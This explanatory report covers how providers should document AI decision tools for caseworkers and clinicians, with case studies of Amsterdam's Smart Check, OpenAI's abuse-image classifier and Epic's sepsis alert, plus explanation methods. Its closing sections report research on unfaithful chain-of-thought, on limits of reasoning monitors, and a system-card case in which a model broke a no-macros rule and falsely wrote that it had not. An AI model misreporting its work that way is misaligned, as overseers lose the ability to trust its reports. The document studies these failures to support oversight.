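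Providers can look for this kind of problem before they write the document. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a statistical method that compared possible targets in the same kind of health data and needed only 1,024 patients to find the least biased one. If the provider has to keep an imperfect target, the document should explain how it differs from what staff want to know and which people the difference affects.

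### Smart Check, a well-explained system that failed

The city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Dutch investigators can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits, so being wrongly flagged can be distressing.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed so that people can see how each input affects the score. It also disclosed far more than most governments do, giving journalists its code, its documentation and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

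Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe a model that flagged welfare applications scoring above 0.56. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age.

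The disclosures also revealed two weaknesses. The city admitted that its way of labelling past cases as "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

In early tests in 2022, the city found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team gave some training cases more weight and others less, and the gap largely disappeared. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the adjusted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

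The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the project anyway. Its feedback persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the tool was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and affected people's fundamental rights. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the adjustment might still leave migrant women worse off, even if migrants as a whole were not. He also questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Improving the model could not have answered the council's objection or this last one, because neither depended on a technical fault. The documentation did help de Zwart to object, since he learned from it what the city was planning.

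The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the old process did and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but admitted that the city couldn't rule out discrimination. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that such a biased tool would have been very hard to justify. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose biases it had also measured.

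Someone who understood the mechanism could have predicted part of this. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which isn't surprising for a model trained on data in which over half the cases were positive. But the reversal of the bias emerged only in a live trial, and the journalists found it harder to explain, even with access to the model.

The city also described the tool to the public in an Algorithm Register entry titled *Researchworthiness* (an automatic translation of the Dutch title). The entry explains the inputs and the human steps well. One employee checks each flag, a second investigates and a third makes the final decision. The entry doesn't give the threshold or mention the subjective labels. It is also misleading about the outcome. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, and marks the tool as out of use.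 But the entry still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

### Whether overseers need to understand the mechanism

Smart Check could be used to argue that overseers need good tests more than explanations. The philosopher Alex John London made the general case for this view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and surrounding tissue because they believed this would prevent the cancer from returning, but trials eventually proved them wrong. London concluded that people should rely on careful testing when they poorly understand the causes of a problem, and that choosing a less accurate model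 because it is easier to understand could lead to deaths.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly, partly because these models are often just as accurate. When the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or income, simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well. In a project Rudin worked on to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting mistakes in the data. In criminal justice, a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

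Later work supports Rudin's claim about accuracy in some fields but not all. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* agrees that black boxes probably aren't more accurate than interpretable models on the kind of tables lenders use, and it counts Smart Check's type of model as interpretable. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems are too complicated for interpretable models. A black box may therefore be hard to avoid in a scan reader, but the provider of a benefits tool would need a good reason to choose one.

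London's argument has a different difficulty, which is that a system's reliability can be hard to establish. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a version of his view called computational reliabilism, on which a person may justifiably believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear whether the system or the human expert is more reliable. The answer may differ depending on whether they are compared across the whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that ordinary people affected by a decision can't reasonably be expected to evaluate a model's reliability, because that takes statistical expertise. Most caseworkers probably lack that expertise too, and would have to trust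 somebody else's tests.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this into account. This argument has some force, since an accurate tool won't help patients if doctors ignore it. But people can be comfortable with a system they understand and still use it badly. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), earlier research suggests that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance.

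For someone writing a document, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their disagreement is mostly about the inside of the model, such as how it weighs and combines its inputs. Most of the facts in the invented tool's table are about the system around the model, and an overseer can know them even if the model is a black box.

London's own position requires some of these facts. He discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. London argues that the model was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on. Nobody can enforce such a limit without knowing what the model predicts and under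 what conditions. The US health tool passed its tests because they measured cost, so an overseer relying on tested reliability would have approved it unless the documents stated what it predicted.

Understanding the model completely wouldn't have been enough either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that an accurate account of what a model computes is different from evidence that its predictions are right, and that even the two together don't show how the world works. A perfect explanation of the health tool would have shown how it predicted future costs from past claims, but a reader would still have needed to know that Black patients often get less care than they need.

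How much an overseer needs to know about a system's mechanism depends on the decision they are making. When they are deciding whether to approve or halt a system, good tests of the right outcome on the people it will score matter more than any description of the model's inner workings. Smart Check's pilot provided such a test. A track record isn't enough for deciding whether to override a single output. A caseworker who knows that most flags are correct still has to decide whether a particular flag is, and that depends on information the tool didn't have.

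Overseers seem to want this kind of knowledge. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, and they asked for more insight into its abilities and decisions. However, the workshops didn't measure whether the extra insight helped them catch more errors.

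### A weak paragraph and a good one

The company behind the invented welfare tool might describe its mechanism to caseworkers like this:

> The tool uses an advanced machine-learning model with 1,200 decision trees and over 200 features. It was trained on extensive historical data and identifies high-risk claims in real time with high accuracy. It supports human judgement and does not replace it.

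A caseworker can't use this paragraph, even if everything in it is true. It leaves out what the claims are at high risk of, and many readers would guess fraud. The number of trees fails the inclusion test. The last sentence sounds like a safeguard, but it doesn't specify what the caseworker should judge or what happens if they do nothing.

A better version, for the same invented tool, would be:

> The tool reads the claim form, the payment history and any changes the claimant has reported. It doesn't read letters or phone notes, and the payment history can be a month old. It estimates how likely an investigation is to find an overpayment. An overpayment isn't necessarily fraud, because many come from honest mistakes or from errors by the office. We trained the tool on past claims that staff had chosen to investigate. Few of those came from self-employed people, so its scores for them are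 a weak guide. Scores run from 0 to 100 and only rank the claims, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance. Every claim that scores 70 or more goes onto your list automatically, without anyone checking it first. The payment continues unless you start an investigation. Scores are often too high for people with irregular hours, so we recommend looking at their payslips first. We retrain the tool every January, and the same claim may then get a different score.

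This version is about four times as long, but it covers all nine facts, and a caseworker could read it in about a minute. Its only technical term is "model". The team manager would need more detail on the threshold, and the compliance officer would need more on the training data, but the added detail wouldn't contradict anything in this version.

The company may be uncomfortable publishing the better version, because it admits to weaknesses and makes claims that the office can check. If the payment history is three months old, a caseworker can prove the document wrong, whereas nobody at the office could disprove a claim of "a high degree of accuracy".

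## Reporting accuracy and errors so that staff can act on them

Exact figures can mislead staff as badly as a vague claim of "high accuracy". Suppose the company behind the invented welfare tool reports a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that the tool flags 5% of the claims that contain no overpayment. If only 1 claim in 100 contains an overpayment, about six out of seven flags are wrong, but many caseworkers would conclude from the reported figures that a flag is usually right.

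### From test results to a caseload

To work out what share of flags will be right, staff need the base rate as well as recall and the false alarm rate. Suppose the invented office receives 100,000 claims, about ten months' worth, and 1% of them contain an overpayment. The tool flags 800 of these 1,000 overpayments. It also flags 5% of the other 99,000 claims, which adds 4,950 false alarms. The caseworkers get 5,750 flags, and 800 of them, or 13.9%, are right.

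The same calculation works for any system that flags cases. With r for recall, b for the base rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The fraction is the share of all claims that the tool flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags, whether correctly or not.

The team manager could raise the threshold from 70 to, say, 85. Suppose this cuts recall to 60% and the false alarm rate to 1%. The table compares the two settings, assuming a caseworker spends 30 minutes on each flag.

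| Per 100,000 claims | Threshold of 70 | Threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 5,750 | 1,590 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 600 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 990 |
| Precision | 13.9% | 37.7% |
| Missed overpayments | 200 | 400 |
| Staff time | 2,875 hours | 795 hours |

The stricter setting saves 2,080 hours but misses twice as many overpayments. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the manager needs to look at the 4,160 claims that score between 70 and 84. Only 200 of them, or 4.8%, contain an overpayment. Caseworkers would spend more than ten hours on these claims for every overpayment they found, compared with about an hour and twenty minutes on claims scoring 85 or more. The precision of 13.9% does not show this difference because it averages a small group of fairly good flags with a large group of poor ones.

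Recall is the hardest of these figures to check, because staff don't see the overpayments that the tool misses unless someone investigates a random sample of unflagged claims. At a threshold of 70, only about 1 unflagged claim in 470 would contain an overpayment, so a sample of 1,000 would turn up about two and could easily turn up none. If the company measured recall on past investigations instead, it tested the tool only on claims that had already looked odd to staff. The document should explain where the recall figure came from and how uncertain it is.

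### When true cases become rarer

Suppose the office redesigns its claim form and people make half as many mistakes, so the base rate falls to 0.5%. The tool now flags 400 overpayments and 4,975 correct claims. Its precision drops from 13.9% to 7.4%, although nobody has changed the model.

The team manager might not notice, because the number of flags would fall only from 5,750 to 5,375, which could pass for normal variation. But the share of flags that caseworkers confirm would fall by almost half, so the document should give a normal range for that share as well as for the weekly count.

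A change in the other direction can make a poor tool look excellent.

| Share of claims with an overpayment | Precision at a threshold of 70 | Precision at a threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 13.9% | 37.7% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 98.4% |

The last row is plausible, since more than half of Smart Check's training cases were positive. A company that tested the invented tool on a similar mix could truthfully report a precision of 94%, even though most of the flags at the office would be wrong.

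The formula also assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes, which may not be true. If the new form prevents the obvious mistakes, the remaining overpayments could be harder to detect, and precision would fall even further. The office can use the formula's estimate for planning but should check it against its own results.

A caseworker doesn't need any of this algebra. The invented tool's document could tell them:

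> Out of every 100 claims on your list, we expect about 14 to contain an overpayment. The other 86 will be false alarms. We measured this when about 1 claim in 100 contained an overpayment. If overpayments become rarer, a larger share of the claims on your list will be false alarms.

The team manager should get the comparison of thresholds too, preferably with more than two of them.

### Setting the threshold from costs

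To choose a threshold, the office has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed overpayment. It can do this by assigning a cost to each type of error. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a missed overpayment, and p the probability that a particular claim contains an overpayment.

Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag might be a false alarm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

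p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs the invented office €100 and a missed overpayment costs €900. Flagging a claim then saves money only if the probability of an overpayment is above 100 / 1,000, or 10%. The office would save money by not flagging claims that score between 70 and 84, because only 4.8% of those flags are right, even though 13.9% of all flags at a threshold of 70 are. Errors would cost €675,000 at a threshold of 70 and €459,000 at 85. The lower threshold would be worth using only if a miss cost at least about 20 times as much as a false alarm.

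The €100 covers staff time but not the hardship to claimants when a false alarm leads to an investigation that holds up their payments for weeks. If the office counted that hardship and put the average cost of a false alarm at €600, the break-even probability would rise to 40%. Even the flags at a threshold of 85 would fall below that, and the office would do better to switch the tool off than to use either setting. A still higher threshold might be worth trying.

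The office has to judge for itself how much a claimant's late rent matters. The provider can help by reporting results at enough thresholds for the office to choose one. If the provider recommends a threshold, it should state how serious it assumed each kind of error to be. Otherwise the office may adopt somebody else's judgement about its claimants without realising it.

The rule assumes that all overpayments are the same size and does not account for limits on staff time. It also leaves out the cost of following up a correct flag, so C_miss should be what the office loses by missing an overpayment, minus what it would have spent on the follow-up.

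### When a score is a probability

The cost rule only works with probabilities, and the invented tool's scores aren't probabilities. A manager who calculated a break-even point of 10% and set the threshold at a score of 10 would send the caseworkers far more flags than they could handle.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. When a calibrated model gives a 10% probability to each of 1,000 claims, about 100 of them contain an overpayment. A model can rank claims well without being calibrated. For instance, halving every score from this model would keep the claims in the same order, but about 10% of the claims scored at 5% would contain an overpayment.

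The company could make its scores usable by reporting what share of claims in each score range contained an overpayment. The figures for the two thresholds already show this roughly, with overpayments in about 0.2% of claims scoring below 70, 4.8% of those scoring 70 to 84, and 37.7% of those scoring 85 or more. With narrower ranges, the manager could find the score at which the share passes 10%.

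Such a table needs regular checks. If the base rate halves, the old probabilities will be much too high, even if the tool ranks claims as well as before. A table that is accurate on average can also be wrong for some claimants, such as the people with irregular hours whom the invented tool scores too high.

### Errors in particular groups

An average can hide a large problem in a small group. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 claims come from people with irregular hours, and the invented tool wrongly flags 14% of their correct claims but 4% of those from everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is still 5%. If recall and the base rate are the same in both groups, 5.5% of the flags on people with irregular hours are right, compared with 16.8% of the flags on everyone else.

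The document should give each group's precision as well as its error rates. Equal error rates don't guarantee equal precision, because precision also depends on the base rate. If overpayments were rarer in one group, a larger share of the flags on its members would be wrong, even if the tool had the same recall and false alarm rate for every group.

The documentation should also give the size of each group. A recall of 61% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way when measured on 75 cases, and about 3.5 points when measured on 750. A compliance officer needs this information to tell whether a gap between groups could be due to chance.

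### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card that puts much of this into practice for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Developers in this field had published almost nothing before. Platforms find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms also use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had called in April for developers to document these tools.

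OpenAI reports tests on a fixed set of images separately from tests in live use, and it has a separate section on what precision means in live use. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI explains why precision on the test set can look very different from precision on real traffic. The base rate is probably a large part of the reason, since abusive images should be much rarer among ordinary uploads than in a set assembled for testing.

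Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimates of how the new classifier compares with its existing tool. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second result follows from the first and is not a separate improvement. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

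The reduction reported in AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) is useful to a manager who already uses the old tool, because it suggests that reviewing work could fall by almost half. A new customer can't plan staffing from it, because precision could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The images also came from ChatGPT, and AiSeek cautions that results on other services may differ.

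Three companies that tested the classifier early got figures that are easy to confuse. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is the classifier's precision at a strict setting. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is its recall for one kind of image. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate also depends on the company's own rules, so it doesn't measure accuracy directly.

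OpenAI says that a score from the classifier can't establish on its own that an image shows abuse, and that people with expertise must review the image. It gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US non-profit that helped to train and test the classifier. In the card, OpenAI says that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and hasn't been tested on video. The second limit is especially easy to act on, because staff at a platform that hosts video know they need another method or their own tests.

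The most serious limit is that the classifier's accuracy differs by race. Its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights this gap. The gap looks even worse as a rate of misses, because the classifier missed about 39 of every 100 images tagged as showing Black children and 10 to 16 of every 100 in the other groups.

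Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the disparity and should now investigate its causes and show improvement. They say abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble real ones, but caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers publish no cards. A buyer who rejected OpenAI's classifier over the 61.3% figure might choose one with a larger, undisclosed gap.

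This assessment comes from people outside OpenAI who had reasons to favour the card. Margaret Mitchell helped to invent the model card, and she, Camille François and J. Nathan Matias had all signed the call in April. François works at ROOST, which makes free software for reviewing flagged images and launched support for the classifier on the day it came out. All three were enthusiastic about the card, but they also criticised the classifier's results.

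Reviewers can't correct the gap by checking flagged images more carefully, because the missed images never reach their queue. But the people who run the system could lower the threshold for everyone and accept more false alarms, make sure a low score never closes a case that a user has reported, or check a sample of unflagged images. ROOST expects disclosures like these to help organisations set thresholds and plan how many reviewers they need. The card would help most if it connected each weakness to a step that staff can take.

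### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be getting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its results varied widely from place to place, and hospitals have had trouble with it for years.

Epic's own documentation listed an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients in Michigan in 2021, they measured an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts that, at the alert threshold, the model's recall was 33% and its precision was 12%. Medical papers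 usually call these sensitivity and positive predictive value. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged didn't have it.

At a precision of 12%, staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. But *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, cites about 109 alerts per true case for the same test. The second figure is much higher because it includes repeated alerts for the same patient, whereas the first counts each patient once. A model can produce repeated alerts because it keeps updating a patient's score during the stay. A nurse has to deal with every alert, so a document that gave only the figure per patient would badly understate the work.

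Counting by patient can also make a model look better than it is. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that many researchers judge such models by each patient's highest score. That score might come after doctors have recognised the sepsis, when an alert is of little use. The document should report how long before diagnosis the alerts came.

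Tests of the first version at different sites produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The next hospital could not have predicted its own result from either Epic's figure or the Michigan figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* similarly found that, across several of Epic's models, results were lower and much more variable in outside tests than in the company's own reports.

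Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas each hospital trains the second on its own patients. The new version also learns to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus. The definition matters when reading the results because it determines which patients count as true cases.

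The second version seems much better at ranking patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But the model still had low precision and a high alert burden, and its results still varied widely between institutions. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, so a model can rank patients very well and still produce mostly false alarms when few of them have sepsis.

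The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some of the alerts. Local testing is necessary because hospitals that train the model on different patients end up with different models, and no single accuracy figure from Epic can describe them all. The provider's documentation for such a system needs to explain how to run a local test, including how many patients to include and what results should stop the launch. Hospitals may have to ask for these instructions, since the US has repealed its model card rule for health software.

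### Misleading ways to report accuracy

Each of these can mislead a reader even if every number is correct.

- **Overall accuracy when true cases are rare.** The invented tool gets 94.9% of claims right at a threshold of 70. A tool that never flagged anything would get 99% right.
- **A false alarm rate that readers mistake for the share of wrong flags.** For the invented tool, the first is 5% and the second is 86%.
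- **The best figure from each threshold.** The invented tool can reach 80% recall and 37.7% precision, but not at the same setting.
- **Precision from a test set with too many true cases.** The base rate in the test belongs next to the result, along with an estimate for the deployer's own base rate.
- **An AUC and nothing else.** It can help a buyer compare two models tested on the same patients, but not predict how many alerts a ward will get.
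- **An improvement without a starting point.** "Half as many false alarms" could mean ten a day or a thousand.
- **Successes that include cases with nothing to catch.** In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an image generator's "thinking" mode has a "safe output" rate of 99.2%, and its ordinary mode 99.1%. Most of the images broke no rules in the first place. Among those that did, the safeguards missed 12.5% in thinking mode and 3.9% in ordinary mode. OpenAI gives all these figures and warns that it chose the prompts to provoke violations, but a reader who looked only at the safe output rates would think the safeguards worked equally well in both modes.
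- **Staff agreement as proof of accuracy.** If caseworkers accept 95% of flags, the tool may be very good, or they may have stopped checking.
- **A result without a version, date or tester.** A hospital using the second version of Epic's model could easily find figures for the first.

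## Describing explanation tools and their limits

Many AI systems show staff a reason next to each output. The invented welfare tool might display "frequent changes in income" beside a score of 90, and a caseworker would naturally assume that this is why the claim scored so high. That assumption is correct only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what drove the model's output. An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing, so staff can't judge faithfulness just by reading it. The document therefore has to explain where the displayed reasons come from, how well they did in tests, and which conclusions they don't support.

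### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the input facts, which engineers call features. One common method uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. The software measures how much the output changes as it adds each fact, then averages that change over every possible order of adding the facts.

Suppose the invented tool used only two facts: whether the claimant's income changes frequently and whether the claimant reported a change late. A typical claim has neither and scores 20. Frequent income changes alone raise the score to 60, a late report alone raises it to 30, and both together raise it to 90.

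| Order in which the software adds the facts | Points from income changes | Points from the late report |
|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Late report first | 90 − 30 = 60 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 50 | 20 |

The two values add up to 70, the gap between this claim's 90 and the typical 20. Ten facts could be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so the software often takes shortcuts or estimates the average from a sample.

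Suppose the caseworker finds that the office recorded the late report by mistake. The screen shows 20 points for it, so the caseworker subtracts 20 from 90, gets 70, and leaves the claim on the list. But without the late report, the tool would score the claim at 60 and wouldn't flag it. The subtraction is wrong because the two facts together add 20 points more than they do separately, and the method splits those points equally between them. To find out how a correction changes the score, somebody has to correct the record and run the tool again.

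The values also depend on what the software compares the claim with. If the company compared it with claims from other people whose income changes often, the starting score would be 60. The income changes would then get 0 points and the late report 30. Both calculations are correct, so the document has to state which comparison the company chose.

To test faithfulness, a developer can replace the top-ranked fact with a typical value, rerun the model, and check that the score moves more than it does for lower-ranked facts. This test can create impossible claims, such as a late report of a change that never happened, and the model's scores for those may mean little. A developer can also try the explanation method on a simple model whose workings are known, although success there doesn't guarantee success on a complicated one. Xuan, Small and colleagues point out in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged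 Sword* that explanations of black-box models only approximate how the model behaves. They cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately produced explanations that made unfair models look fair.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only the score. It isn't evidence that the claim contains an overpayment, because the software produces reasons for false alarms in the same way. A fact that isn't on the caseworker's screen may still have affected the score, since most displays show only the top few factors.

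### A language model's written reasoning

Some systems use a language model that writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It can leave out things that changed the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one of the answers. They select the cases where the hint changed the model's choice, then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

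*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hints in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, but only 35.5% for hints that encouraged consistency with an earlier answer.

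A buyer shouldn't treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model. Young previously applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The document should also specify whether staff see the full reasoning, a summary or just the final answer. In a keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers, so an overseer who sees only the final answer would miss most of them. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the information, though final answers may simply leave out most of the reasoning.

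*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to office work. AI assistants often pick up information from emails and files that they open through software tools. The researchers gave 15 models 5,000 prompts containing clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. In one scenario, the user faced a county board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clues were either in the user's message or in a file that a tool returned, and they were either plain summaries or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

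When an answer followed the preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the clue came through a tool than in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. The researchers used an AI judge to read the transcripts, and a second judge gave different rates but the same overall pattern.

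One study tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor notice that the model has tailored its answer to a preference. For the stronger of two AI monitors, reading the reasoning helped detectably only when the preference was in the user's message.

Suppose the invented benefits office used a language model to summarise claimants' files, and one file contained an old email in which a colleague called the claimant dishonest. The email could make the summary harsher without appearing in the model's reasoning, so an overseer can't rule out an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. Incomplete reasoning can still help overseers catch problems. If it mentions something improper, such as the claimant's nationality, the overseer should escalate it.

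### Readings of a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have begun to translate these into ordinary language, hoping to find information the model uses but doesn't write down.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward them for being true.

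Researchers can test a reading by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the readings suggested that it was going to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text of the readings to refer to a mouse, converted the edit back into numbers and added them to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house", so the readings had captured only part of what determined the rhyme.

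Researchers can also compare a reading with the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the readings contained many false claims about that text. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the readings of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues tested four readers that Anthropic had released for other companies' models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the readings were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For example, one source sentence gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a reading gave three other names. The readings still contained useful information. A separate AI that saw only the readings correctly answered 79% to 86% of multiple-choice questions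 about features such as the text's topic or tense.

These figures don't measure how often the readings are wrong about the model itself, since a model can represent something that isn't in the text. But if a reader invents names that people can check, its claims about things they can't check deserve suspicion too. More training may not solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained their own readers, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved, although a different training method slowed the increase.

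The readings also come without any indication of how certain they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence for a related kind of tool, which had to recover a secret word from a model's activations. The best approach was to list the possible answers in advance and have the tool score each one. That works for a specific question, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem may not be able to list the possible answers.

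Percentages derived from readings are especially easy to misunderstand. To estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented a task as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readings at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if even one reading suggested a test. Sampling additional points could have raised the percentage but not lowered it. A news article ran under the headline *Claude Suspects It's Being Tested 26% of the Time*, although the researchers warn that their percentages are useful for comparing situations, not for measuring what the model believes.

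### Internal evidence in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations, includes a good deal of this evidence. One chart shows emotion-related activations before the model took a destructive action. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the card, activations for positive emotions rose from +0.25 to +0.6 over the five preceding actions. The unit is Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

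A non-specialist could do very little with this chart. It doesn't show at what level to stop the model, and an organisation using the model wouldn't normally see its activations anyway.

In another example from the card, Anthropic told the model to complete a task without macros (small stored routines). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The readings described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but the visible output didn't mention a grader. Even if the readings are wrong about the motive, the script shows that the statement was false. Overseers therefore need to check the work itself, because the model's own statement that it followed a rule isn't enough.

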